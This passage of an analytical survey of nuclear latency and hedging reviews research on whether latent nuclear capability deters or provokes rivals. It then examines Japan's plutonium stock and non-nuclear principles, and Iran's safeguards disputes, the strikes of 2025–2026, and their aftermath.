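The fifth premise matters most when a state threatens only to acquire a bomb, because a rival has no reason to hold back if it expects the state to build one anyway. The premise matters less for delayed attack, and it works against deterrence by doubt, because a state that proves it has no bomb removes the suspicion that deters rivals.

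The last premise requires considerable foresight from foreign leaders, and Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, thought it imprudent to count on that. Leaders may also see the danger and accept it. During the Falklands War in 1982, White House staff predicted that a humiliating defeat would make an Argentine nuclear weapon "virtually guaranteed". Britain fought on and won, and Argentina never built one.

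### The argument that latency provokes

Critics such as Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought that states relying on latency would be less secure. Their argument uses many of the same facts:

1. The same plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so rivals cannot be sure what the state intends.
2. If it built a bomb, its rivals would be less safe and would have less bargaining power.
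3. Rivals can act against it much more cheaply before it has a bomb than afterwards.
4. They can delay or stop the programme with sanctions or air strikes, or build bombs of their own in case this fails.
5. They therefore act early.

Both arguments depend on the state being able to build a bomb fairly soon. They differ on whether outsiders can stop it and whether they believe it will hold back if left alone. Latency is most provocative when rivals expect the state to build a bomb anyway and know of a few vulnerable sites whose destruction would set the programme back. It is less provocative when the state accepts inspections and does no work useful only for weapons.

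Preventive attacks are a real risk. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an enemy's nuclear plants. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor because its prime minister believed Iraq would otherwise soon have several bombs.

### Effects on military conflict

Researchers have reached conflicting results on whether latent states face fewer attacks. Fuhrmann and Tkach compared pairs of states year by year from 1945 to 2000. They found that a latent state was nearly 40% less likely than a similar non-latent state to be the target of a militarised dispute, anything from a threat of force to a war. The association remained after they adjusted for whether the state was trying to build a bomb. They called the evidence preliminary and did not claim to have shown that latency caused the difference.

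In 2017, Mehta and Whitlark tested how latency related to several military and bargaining outcomes and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Two years later they were more cautious, writing that the deterrent benefits "may be overstated" and that the question needed more research.

Selection effects make both results hard to interpret. Whitlark and Mehta found that states with lasting rivalries are more likely to become latent. Such states probably face more conflict anyway, which would make latency look more harmful than it is. But a government may build a sensitive plant only when it is fairly confident that nobody will attack, which would make latency look protective.

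In a 2024 book, Fuhrmann tries to deal with this by looking at what changes after a state becomes latent and by separating restrained programmes from unrestrained ones, which he thinks earlier studies needed to do. His statistical tests and twenty case studies suggest that states with restrained programmes had fewer international crises after becoming latent, and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. States racing for a bomb got less reliable protection and faced a higher risk of preventive attack and arms races.

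In one test, Fuhrmann used votes at the United Nations to measure how similar the foreign policies of pairs of rivals were from 1946 to 2010. After one rival became latent, the similarity rose by 8 to 12% if its programme was restrained and fell by 10 to 32% if it was not, compared with similar pairs in which neither state had become latent. This is a better design than simply comparing latent states with others, but the results do not show which rival changed its votes. The latent state might have moved towards its rival, and that would hardly be evidence of its influence.

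Fuhrmann judged restraint by what the latent state was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals believed. He acknowledges this and therefore relies more on the case studies. A government may also choose restraint because it expects relations with its rival to improve, in which case the improvement might have happened without the plant.

### Sanctions and concessions

The evidence that latency invites pressure is somewhat stronger. Even allies have faced such pressure, sometimes before they had a plant. When South Korea wanted to buy a reprocessing plant from France in 1975, the American ambassador proposed warning South Korea that its whole security relationship with the United States was at risk.

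The pressure varies, however. *Hedging Our Bets* reports that the United States tends to co-operate more with latent states whose programmes are in the open. For example, it gave Japan substantial military and economic help after 1972. *Atomic Ambiguity* argues that uncertainty about a latent state's intentions gives the United States a reason to co-operate with it, though not with every such state. Whitlark and Mehta suggest that the United States may co-operate to keep these states from acquiring weapons, and that close relations also give it more to withhold later.

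Latent states have also tried to use their position to win concessions. Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, finds that some states won concessions from superpowers but many others failed. The book compares Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. According to New Books Network's summary, it argues that a state must convince others both that it could build a bomb and that it won't if it gets what it wants. The threat is weak if the state has too little technology, and the promise is weak if it has too much. Volpe finds that the best time to bargain is around the point when a state becomes able to make weapon material.

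Fuhrmann disagrees in part, arguing that being closer to a bomb is better for deterrence as long as the state can still reassure others. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem because Volpe studies states that want something new, while Fuhrmann mostly studies states that want to be left alone. A superpower that makes concessions in return for restraint needs to trust that the restraint will last. Volpe's four countries all tried to bargain with their latency, so the cases are better for explaining how such bargaining works than for estimating how often it succeeds.

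American allies may have gained the most from latency. Fuhrmann found that the United States eventually stationed more troops in allied countries that had become latent and had restrained programmes, perhaps to reassure them so that they would not build a bomb. But a growing threat from a neighbour could lead an ally to develop sensitive technology and the United States to send troops, even if latency itself had no effect.

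This kind of leverage also depends on the United States opposing the ally getting nuclear weapons. President Donald Trump has previously endorsed the idea of Japan having them. If that became American policy, Japan could no longer gain anything from Washington by hinting that it might build them.

### The attacks on Iran

In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the technology for latent deterrence but had not convinced American and Israeli officials that it would stop short of a bomb. Fuhrmann wrote that Iran could still threaten delayed retaliation or create doubt if it persuaded potential attackers that its programme would survive a strike. Two months later, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities.

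The attacks fit the provocation argument well and count against part of Fuhrmann's theory. His 2024 book argued that states with operating enrichment plants are harder to attack because their sites are scattered and partly buried, and because bombing them could spread radioactive material. Iran had all these advantages and was attacked anyway. Iran may still be able to rebuild, so the attacks do not settle whether outsiders can permanently stop a programme like its own.

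One case cannot overturn an average taken from many countries, and Fuhrmann had warned of preventive strikes where rivals expect a bomb. But this exception makes the theory harder to test, because whether or not a latent state is attacked, the outcome can be explained by how convincing its restraint was. A fair test would require researchers to judge what rivals believed before learning whether an attack followed.

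In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, published in August 2026, Fuhrmann still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan especially well placed to benefit. All three can make weapon material, and few foreign observers think they are building a bomb. But they also have defence treaties with the United States, which makes it hard to tell how much protection their latency adds.

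## Nuclear hedging and the case of Japan

Hedging is latency plus an intention to keep the option of building a weapon, which outsiders have to infer. Japan is the usual example. It has a fuller range of fuel-making technology than any other non-nuclear-weapon state, yet specialists still disagree about whether it is hedging.

### Why intent is hard to observe

In the 1960s, people feared that dozens of states would soon have nuclear weapons. Levite developed the idea of hedging in *Never Say Never Again* (2003) to explain why this had not happened. He argued that many governments had instead reversed course, held back or hedged, and he described hedging as a strategy "lying between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback". He credited this restraint mostly to the United States, which had created a political climate that discouraged governments from going further.

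A hedging government looks much like one that has given up the bomb, and also like one that is quietly working towards it. Levite and Dalton (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* why outsiders struggle to tell the three apart. Leaders may disagree or be undecided, and a programme that takes decades to build will probably outlast several governments. Leaders might also play down their interest in a bomb to avoid sanctions, or exaggerate it to win concessions. Even a country's leader can be badly informed, as when Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein technically impossible progress.

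### Technical, insurance and hard hedging

The political scientist Vipin Narang divides hedgers into three types in the 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb*. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book, describes the questions Narang uses:

1. Does the state face an acute security threat? If not, it is a technical hedger, which develops useful technology without saying much about weapons.
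2. If it does face one, has a great power formally promised to defend it? If so, it is an insurance hedger, which would build a bomb if the promise failed.
3. If nobody has promised to defend it, do its politicians agree on wanting a bomb? If not, it is a hard hedger. If they do agree, it stops hedging and starts a weapons programme.

The examples below come from MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*.

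| Type | Attitude to the bomb | Signs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Not now, and silent about later | Broad fuel-making work, no acute threat | Argentina, Brazil |
| Insurance | Not now, but later if a protector withdraws | Leaders link their restraint to an ally's promise | Japan, Germany |
| Hard | Not now, but openly possible later | No protector, and an unresolved argument at home | Sweden, Switzerland |

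Narang's questions are useful because a state's threats and alliances are easier to see than its intentions. But Shaw points out that the book covers only states that explored getting nuclear weapons. The questions are therefore more useful for classifying hedgers than for establishing whether a state is hedging. An American ally with a dangerous neighbour and an enrichment plant would look like an insurance hedger even if it had built the plant only to make fuel.

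Narang has more direct evidence for Japan. Japan has told the United States that it would want its own bomb if it lacked a firm American guarantee, and Satoshi Morimoto, while defence minister, called the civilian nuclear programme a "latent deterrent". Narang finds that Japanese leaders of all parties hint at a bomb whenever the region becomes more dangerous, and that the United States responds by repeating its guarantee.

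### Rokkasho and the 1988 agreement

Japan's commercial enrichment and reprocessing plants are both in Rokkasho, a village in the northern prefecture of Aomori. The enrichment plant opened in 1992 and makes low-enriched uranium with centrifuges. Its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, had to replace the original centrifuges. When the plant restarted in 2023 after a long halt, it had too little capacity to supply one large reactor.

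The reprocessing plant was designed to treat 800 tonnes of used fuel a year and separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium, or 1,000 significant quantities. Construction began in 1993, and the company hoped to finish in 1997. In August 2024 it announced its 27th delay, to the year ending in March 2027. The plant was still unfinished in September 2026, and the policy of reusing spent fuel had no clear path forward, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

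Japan needed American permission for reprocessing because much of its reactor fuel came from the United States. In 1977 the Carter administration, which opposed reprocessing, held up Japan's first plant, at Tokai, until the two governments reached a compromise. Japan wanted to avoid negotiating each case. Under an agreement that took effect in July 1988, the United States consented in advance, for thirty years, to reprocessing and plutonium use at agreed facilities. The agreement also let Japan send used fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing.

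The United States may suspend its consent if the risk of proliferation or the threat to its own security rises significantly. Since 2018 the agreement has continued without a fixed end date, and either government can end it on six months' notice. Few countries have such generous terms. Japan's latency therefore has American approval. This fits Narang's picture of an ally that keeps a nuclear option in case its protector leaves, but it would also fit an ally that only wanted a dependable energy policy.

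### Forty-four tonnes of plutonium

*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives the country's holdings of separated plutonium at the end of 2025.

| Location | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Japan: reprocessing plants | 3.8 |
| Japan: fuel fabrication plant | 3.9 |
| Japan: reactors and laboratories | 2.2 |
| Britain | 21.7 |
| France | 12.8 |
| Total | 44.4 |

The 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium in Japan matter most for latency, because the British and French governments could refuse to ship the rest. The IAEA's planning figure for one significant quantity is 8 kg, so the stock in Japan amounts to more than 1,200 significant quantities. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, the other non-nuclear-weapon states in the report, held almost none at the end of 2024.

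Japan separated no plutonium in 2025, and its reactors did not start using any. Its domestic stock still grew by 1.3 tonnes because a shipment of mixed-oxide fuel arrived from France for two reactors at Takahama. Japan's plutonium in Britain is harder to use up because Britain closed its mixed-oxide fuel factory in 2011.

*Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, describes this stock as reactor-grade, though people sometimes wrongly call it weapon-grade. Weapon-grade plutonium is usually more than 90% plutonium-239, while plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 together make up only about two-thirds of Japan's stock. Reactor-grade plutonium can make a bomb go off too early, and its extra heat and radiation make weapon parts harder to produce and store. Japan did have some weapon-grade plutonium for research, but sent it to the United States in 2016.

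Reactor-grade plutonium is still a proliferation concern. The US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that even a simple, first-generation bomb made from it would reliably yield one or a few kilotons, enough to devastate the centre of a city, and that an advanced state could build a much better one. Japan has the industry of such a state. Before building a bomb, it would have to separate the plutonium from the uranium in its mixed-oxide powder and fuel, and then make it into metal.

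### Secret studies and public principles

Japanese governments have considered nuclear weapons several times. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, by Samuels and Schoff, reports that in 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had government lawyers declare that the constitution allowed such weapons for self-defence. In 1967, three years after China tested its first bomb, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country.

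From 1968 to 1970, Sato secretly explored whether Japan could and should develop the capability to make nuclear weapons (Kuramitsu 2026, *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles*). In a 1969 policy study, the Foreign Ministry went further, saying Japan would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons", whether or not it joined the NPT. The study is the best documentary evidence that some officials wanted to hedge.

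Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, finds that government studies in 1968, 1970 and 1995 all concluded that the costs of building nuclear weapons would outweigh the benefits. Takuya Kubo, a senior defence official, gave some of the reasons in 1971. He argued that Japan was so small and densely populated that it would lose more than it gained in a nuclear exchange, and that its enemies were unlikely to believe it would use the weapons.

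Japan signed the NPT in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. Its parliament adopted the three non-nuclear principles in a 1971 resolution but never made them law, and governments interpreted the ban on bringing in nuclear weapons rather loosely. A secret understanding in 1960 let American ships carry nuclear weapons through Japanese waters, and in 1969 Sato and President Richard Nixon secretly agreed that the United States could bring weapons back in an extreme emergency. Sato received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, although he privately called the principles "nonsense".

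### What leaders said in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that Japan's three non-nuclear principles were "a policy guideline at this stage". She declined to say whether they would appear in the country's revised security documents. The next month the press reported that one of her advisers thought Japan should have its own nuclear weapons. From July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, repeatedly called for discussing nuclear policy "without taboo", according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). On 14 October Takaichi said that Japan still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in the documents. The government planned to finish the documents by the end of the year.

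Most of this debate is about American weapons. In a 2024 book, Takaichi questioned only the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan, which she called unrealistic for a country that expects American nuclear protection. The United States plans to put a new nuclear cruise missile on attack submarines by about 2034, and those submarines would probably visit Japanese ports. Albessard therefore sees the debate as an effort to strengthen the alliance. *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a column from China's state news agency, calls a change to this ban the easiest first step towards Japan's own nuclear ambitions.

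Albessard's interpretation fits the public statements better, because a government that wanted its own bomb would gain little from letting American submarines into port. The adviser's remark was about Japanese weapons, but the government did not adopt that view. The public is divided even on whether to keep the principles. In a December 2025 poll that Kuramitsu cites, 46% wanted to keep them and 39% wanted to review them.

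### Strategy or energy policy

Samuels and Schoff think Japan hedges deliberately, repeatedly asking the United States to confirm its protection while maintaining the foundations of a weapons programme. They point out that Japan has continued with reprocessing and fast breeder reactors, which are meant to produce more plutonium than they use, although other countries gave up breeders as too costly and dangerous. *Japan's nuclear latency* (Albessard, 2022) reports that members of former prime minister Shinzo Abe's circle openly argued for hedging.

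The main alternative explanation is energy policy. Japan imports nearly all its fuel, and its first long-term nuclear plan aimed at breeder reactors and reprocessing in 1956, eight years before China's first test and long before states negotiated the NPT. Albessard considers it impossible to prove that leaders ever co-ordinated a strategy of latency. He also lists obstacles to a bomb, including gaps in Japan's knowledge of detonation, metalworking and miniaturising warheads.

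Energy policy explains why Japan started reprocessing better than it explains why Japan has continued. Buying fresh uranium is cheaper than recycling plutonium, and Japan's main breeder reactor, Monju, hardly ever ran before the government decided in 2016 to close it. But by then Japan had spent huge sums on the Rokkasho reprocessing plant and made promises to the people who live near it.

Aomori accepted used fuel from the rest of Japan for reprocessing, not permanent storage. Under a 1998 agreement, the operator must remove the fuel if reprocessing becomes too difficult. Associated Press' *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026) reports that Japan is running out of storage space, so the operator would have few places to send the fuel. Cancelling the reprocessing plant could therefore force some reactors to shut.

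The government faced this problem in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster. It wanted to phase out nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, which would have left Japan with little use for more plutonium. But the village assembly in Rokkasho demanded that the fuel already there be taken away if reprocessing stopped, and the government decided to continue reprocessing. The threat from Rokkasho was public and immediate, and it is enough to explain the decision, though supporters of the hedging explanation might say that the government also wanted to keep its option of a bomb.

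The size of the Rokkasho plant also counts against hedging as the main reason for it. A state that wanted only an option would need a small fraction of that capacity and would care more about practising the other steps in making a bomb. But energy policy cannot explain the 1969 study or Morimoto's remark. Most likely, energy planners and local bargains created and sustained the programme, while some leaders valued the option it gave them and occasionally reminded Washington of it. That makes Japan a hedger in a fairly weak sense, since it would probably have most of the same plants without any interest in a bomb. Secret work on plutonium metal or warhead explosives would be much stronger evidence of hedging than another delay at Rokkasho.

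### South Korea's more open debate

South Korea has much less capability than Japan, but its politicians talk about hedging more openly. The country had a weapons programme in the 1970s, and *Policy Implications of Nuclear Hedging* (Dalton, 2019) notes that later revelations of unsafeguarded research on plutonium and highly enriched uranium revived suspicions about its aims. It has no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant, though it is negotiating with the United States over both. Many politicians and some former officials say they want "nuclear latency" and explain that they mean the ability to build a weapon.

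Albessard attributes the difference partly to geography and history. North Korea is less than 100 km from Seoul, and South Korea has no equivalent of the political legacy of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. South Korea's openness makes its intent easier to observe but also weakens its civilian case for enrichment. Even if its reactors could use the fuel, other governments would remember that supporters of an enrichment plant had called it a route to a bomb.

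### Why Japan causes less alarm than Iran

Japan and Iran also differ in several ways unrelated to alliances. Japan declared its main plants, whereas Iran built some of its plants in secret. Japan has the Additional Protocol in force, and in June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. Japan's reactors can burn plutonium in mixed-oxide fuel, while Iran had no evident civilian use for its uranium enriched to 60%.

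Trust also affects how governments judge a country's nuclear activities. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its records for the Tokai plant showed 206 kg less plutonium than expected after 25 years of operation, enough for about twenty-five bombs by the IAEA's measure. It later reduced the gap to 59 kg and blamed measurement errors and losses in waste. This explanation was plausible because reprocessing plants are hard to audit, and few governments treated the gap as a sign of a weapons programme. They would have been much more worried by a similar gap in Iran. China trusts Japan much less than Japan's allies do.

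A rule could take account of the legitimate differences without naming anyone's friends. Levite and Dalton suggest three questions to add to the IAEA's checks on whether a state's declarations are correct and complete:

- Does each activity match its stated civilian purpose in scale and timing?
- Do separate activities fit together as a path to a weapon?
- Does the programme have the normal features of a civilian one, such as safety and liability arrangements?

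Japan does well on the last two questions but less well on the first, because of its plutonium stock. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2025) says the country will hold no plutonium without a specific purpose and will reduce its stock, but a plan to use the material years from now can count as a purpose. A stricter rule might limit each country to the plutonium its reactors will use in the next three years, and forbid further reprocessing until its stock falls below that amount. Japan would have trouble meeting this limit if its reactors kept using as little plutonium as they did in 2025. The rule would still be harsher on Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, because no power reactor needs it.

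Levite and Dalton want states at the nuclear threshold, which they put at roughly three to six months from a first device, to accept extra transparency and give credible assurances that they will go no further. They think Japan could probably build a bomb within months. But their definition of a threshold state also requires an intention to keep the option of a bomb, and they see little public evidence that Japan has active plans for one. A rule based only on the time needed to build a bomb would therefore be stricter on Japan. Under their definition, Japan could avoid the extra duties as long as other governments believed it did not intend to keep the option open, and its allies would be the most likely to believe this.

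## Iran's nuclear hedging inside the treaty, 2002 to 2026

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. The treaty did not forbid the enrichment plants Iran built as a member. Iran most clearly breached the safeguards agreement, by hiding material and experiments from inspectors. Governments still disagree about whether it also broke its promise not to make nuclear weapons.

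### The secret plants of 2002

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The heavy water was for a reactor that would have been well suited to making plutonium. Neither site by itself clearly broke the rules. Iran's safeguards arrangements then required it to describe a new plant to the IAEA only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and Natanz had none yet. A heavy-water plant handles no nuclear material, so the IAEA does not count it as a nuclear facility.

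In 2003, inspectors found that Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, had used some of it to test centrifuges, and had separated a little plutonium in a Tehran laboratory. A state may carry out these activities under safeguards, but it has to declare the material, which Iran had failed to do for years.

In October 2003, Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, which it applied provisionally until February 2006. The IAEA's board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, shortly after Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Inspectors had reported most of the breaches two years earlier, so diplomacy clearly affected the timing. This gives some support to Iran's complaint that the process was political, although the breaches were real.

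### The weapons work that stopped in 2003

Iran also had a secret weapons project, the Amad Plan. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted it in the autumn of 2003. In December 2015 the IAEA similarly described a co-ordinated effort before the end of 2003 and some scattered work until 2009. It judged that Iran had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills.

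Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, attributes Iran's 2003 halt of its weapons project to international pressure and the risk of a military attack. In March of that year, the United States had invaded neighbouring Iraq and removed Saddam Hussein, who had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. Iran had therefore lost one of its main reasons to want a bomb just as continuing the project became more dangerous.

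The United States concluded that Iran's undeclared programme was meant to produce nuclear weapons and therefore violated Article II, as Goodman notes. The IAEA rules on compliance with safeguards agreements, not with Article II, and the treaty has no court to decide whether a state has violated it. Under the Foster criteria, work aimed at acquiring an explosive would tend to show a violation. But nobody has shown that Iran built a prototype, and Iran denies ever having had a weapons programme. The American conclusion seems reasonable, since warhead studies have no civilian purpose, but a government that thinks "manufacture" begins with making weapon parts could still reject it.

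### Sanctions and a ban on enrichment

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. That July the council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, and when Iran refused, it imposed several rounds of sanctions, the last in 2010. The NPT still allowed enrichment under safeguards, but Iran was now violating a binding order by continuing to enrich. Iran called the order illegal, arguing that it conflicted with Article IV.

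In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second Iranian enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about it only a few days earlier. In 2003 Iran had accepted a stricter reporting rule, modified Code 3.1, under which a state must describe a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran argued that it had gone back to the old 180-day rule in 2007. The IAEA replied that a state cannot change such an arrangement alone. The IAEA's argument is stronger, because the rule would be worthless if a state could drop it before starting a secret plant.

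### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted limits that the NPT does not impose, in return for sanctions relief. By 2025 it had exceeded most of those limits.

| Subject | Limit in the 2015 agreement | Duration | Position in June 2025, before the strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
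| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 15 years | 60% |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 200 kg | 15 years | About 9,875 kg |
| Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years | Enriching to 60% |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years | Thousands more, many of them advanced |
| Inspection | Additional Protocol and extra monitoring | Up to 25 years for some measures | Basic safeguards only |

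Iran also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. American officials estimated that, under the agreement, Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

The Security Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231, which ended the earlier sanctions resolutions once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. According to the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the resolution would expire ten years after the agreement's "Adoption Day", on 18 October 2025. Until then, any participant could bring the old sanctions back by reporting a serious breach, and no permanent member could veto their return.

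Critics, including Israel's government, objected that the 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran keep enriching uranium and that its main limits would expire. Supporters answered that the NPT sets no limits on enrichment, so fifteen years of limits was an improvement. This is a good defence of the agreement as a way to gain time, but Iran would have been free to build a very large enrichment industry once the limits expired.

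### From 3.67% to 60%

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran kept to them for another year, then began exceeding them one at a time in 2019. It started enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

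These steps arguably broke the 2015 agreement, though Iran said that the American withdrawal entitled it to reduce its own commitments. They did not break the NPT. Iran said the 60% uranium was for medical isotopes, but it converted only a few kilograms into material for making them. In the earlier example of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 992 atoms to reach weapon grade, and by 60% it has removed all but about 4 of them.

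Iran had a weaker legal position on inspections. In February 2021 it stopped applying both the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified, and the IAEA's modified Code 3.1, which the agency considered binding. Among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran does not apply modified Code 3.1, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so they could no longer count the centrifuges Iran had in storage.

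By late 2024, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimated that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium in a week or less. It would need only four cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, and part of its stock of uranium enriched to 60%. If Iran delayed an inspection, the IAEA might not detect the enrichment in time. The estimate did not include the time needed to build a weapon.

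### The finding and the strikes of June 2025

Since 2019, inspectors had been investigating traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Some of their leads came from documents that Israeli agents had stolen from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Western officials suspect the traces come from the weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran answered that in 2015 the IAEA's board had closed the questions about its past. The agency still needed to know where the uranium had gone, because a state must account for nuclear material however old it is.

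On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to co-operate over undeclared material and sites amounted to non-compliance. The finding did not concern Iran's enrichment to 60%, which inspectors had been watching.

Israel attacked the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, at Natanz and Fordow. Israel said it had acted to prevent an Iranian bomb. The NPT has no rule about attacking nuclear plants, but IAEA members had declared in resolutions that armed attacks on peaceful plants violate the UN Charter. Iran's critics could reply that the programme was not entirely peaceful, a claim the IAEA could neither confirm nor rule out.

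Iran suspended co-operation with the IAEA under a law signed on 2 July 2025. The two sides agreed in Cairo on 9 September to resume inspections gradually, but Iran took no steps to carry this out. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which returned at the end of September. After the IAEA board passed another resolution criticising Iran in November, Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

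The IAEA and Western governments hold that the return of the sanctions also restored the order to suspend enrichment. Iran, Russia and China consider the European move invalid and say that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025. Governments therefore disagree about whether Iran could legally enrich uranium if it became able to do so again.

### The missing uranium and the uninspected plant

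The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. They have not seen Iran's stock since June 2025, and Iran has not reported what happened to it.

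Some of the uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance early in 2026. Workers might have been repairing the tunnels, guarding the stock or moving it, and the IAEA cannot tell which.

Isfahan may also contain a new enrichment plant. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA wrote in its November 2026 report that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. The uncertainty matters because even a small plant next to a stock of 60% uranium would be enough for the last stage of enrichment. Nobody outside Iran has shown that centrifuges are running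 there.

Iran's UN ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western powers replied in November that IAEA head Rafael Grossi saw no technical obstacle. Rubble and unexploded bombs could justify some delay, but they do not explain why Iran has not sent the written report on its uranium that its safeguards agreement requires, or why it did not take up an offer to review the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran.

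A better explanation for Iran's silence is that telling inspectors where the uranium is might also tell Israel and the United States where to bomb. Iran referred to its "essential security considerations" in a February 2026 letter to the IAEA. The fear is understandable, but the safeguards agreement makes no exception for it. If it did, any state under threat could hide its nuclear material.

### The war of 2026

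The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, which Grossi attended. On 28 February, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again. Strikes damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged the heavy-water plant near Arak. At Bushehr, the site of Iran's only working power reactor, a structure about 350 metres from the reactor was destroyed or damaged.

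The two governments reportedly reached a preliminary deal to halt the war, but fighting resumed. In early September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. Iran International described that month's fighting as limited exchanges rather than a sustained bombing campaign. By November the fighting had died down without a settlement, and Euronews reported that the American midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for the time being.

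Inspectors returned to Bushehr in June and September 2026 but have visited none of the bombed sites. The board again found Iran in non-compliance in June. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto new measures.

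Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry denied any breach and blamed the attacks for the lack of access. This rebuts part of the case against Iran, since no safeguards agreement was written with bombed plants in mind. But the board made its original finding, about failures going back six years, the day before the attacks began.

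The IAEA reported in November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This is not evidence that Iran has diverted any, because inspectors would have to report the same thing if the uranium were lying untouched under the rubble.

### Strategy, delayed bomb or bargaining chip

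Specialists explain Iran's behaviour in three main ways. Brewer thinks Iran has hedged deliberately since 2003, and places it among Narang's hard hedgers. It stopped its dedicated weapons project but kept improving its enrichment and preserved some of its earlier weapons knowledge. For years it could have quickly made the material for a bomb but did not. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the suspended programme.

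Others think Iran always wanted a bomb and was waiting for the pressure to ease. The secret plants fit this explanation, and so does the timing of the 2003 halt. Until mid-2024 American intelligence agencies said that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, but Brewer believes Iran then quietly moved closer to one. In August 2024 FDD's *Deterring Iran’s Dash to the Bomb* warned that Iran appeared to be about to advance its weapons programme significantly and might present the next American president with a fait accompli. Iran had no known bomb when Trump took office in January 2025.

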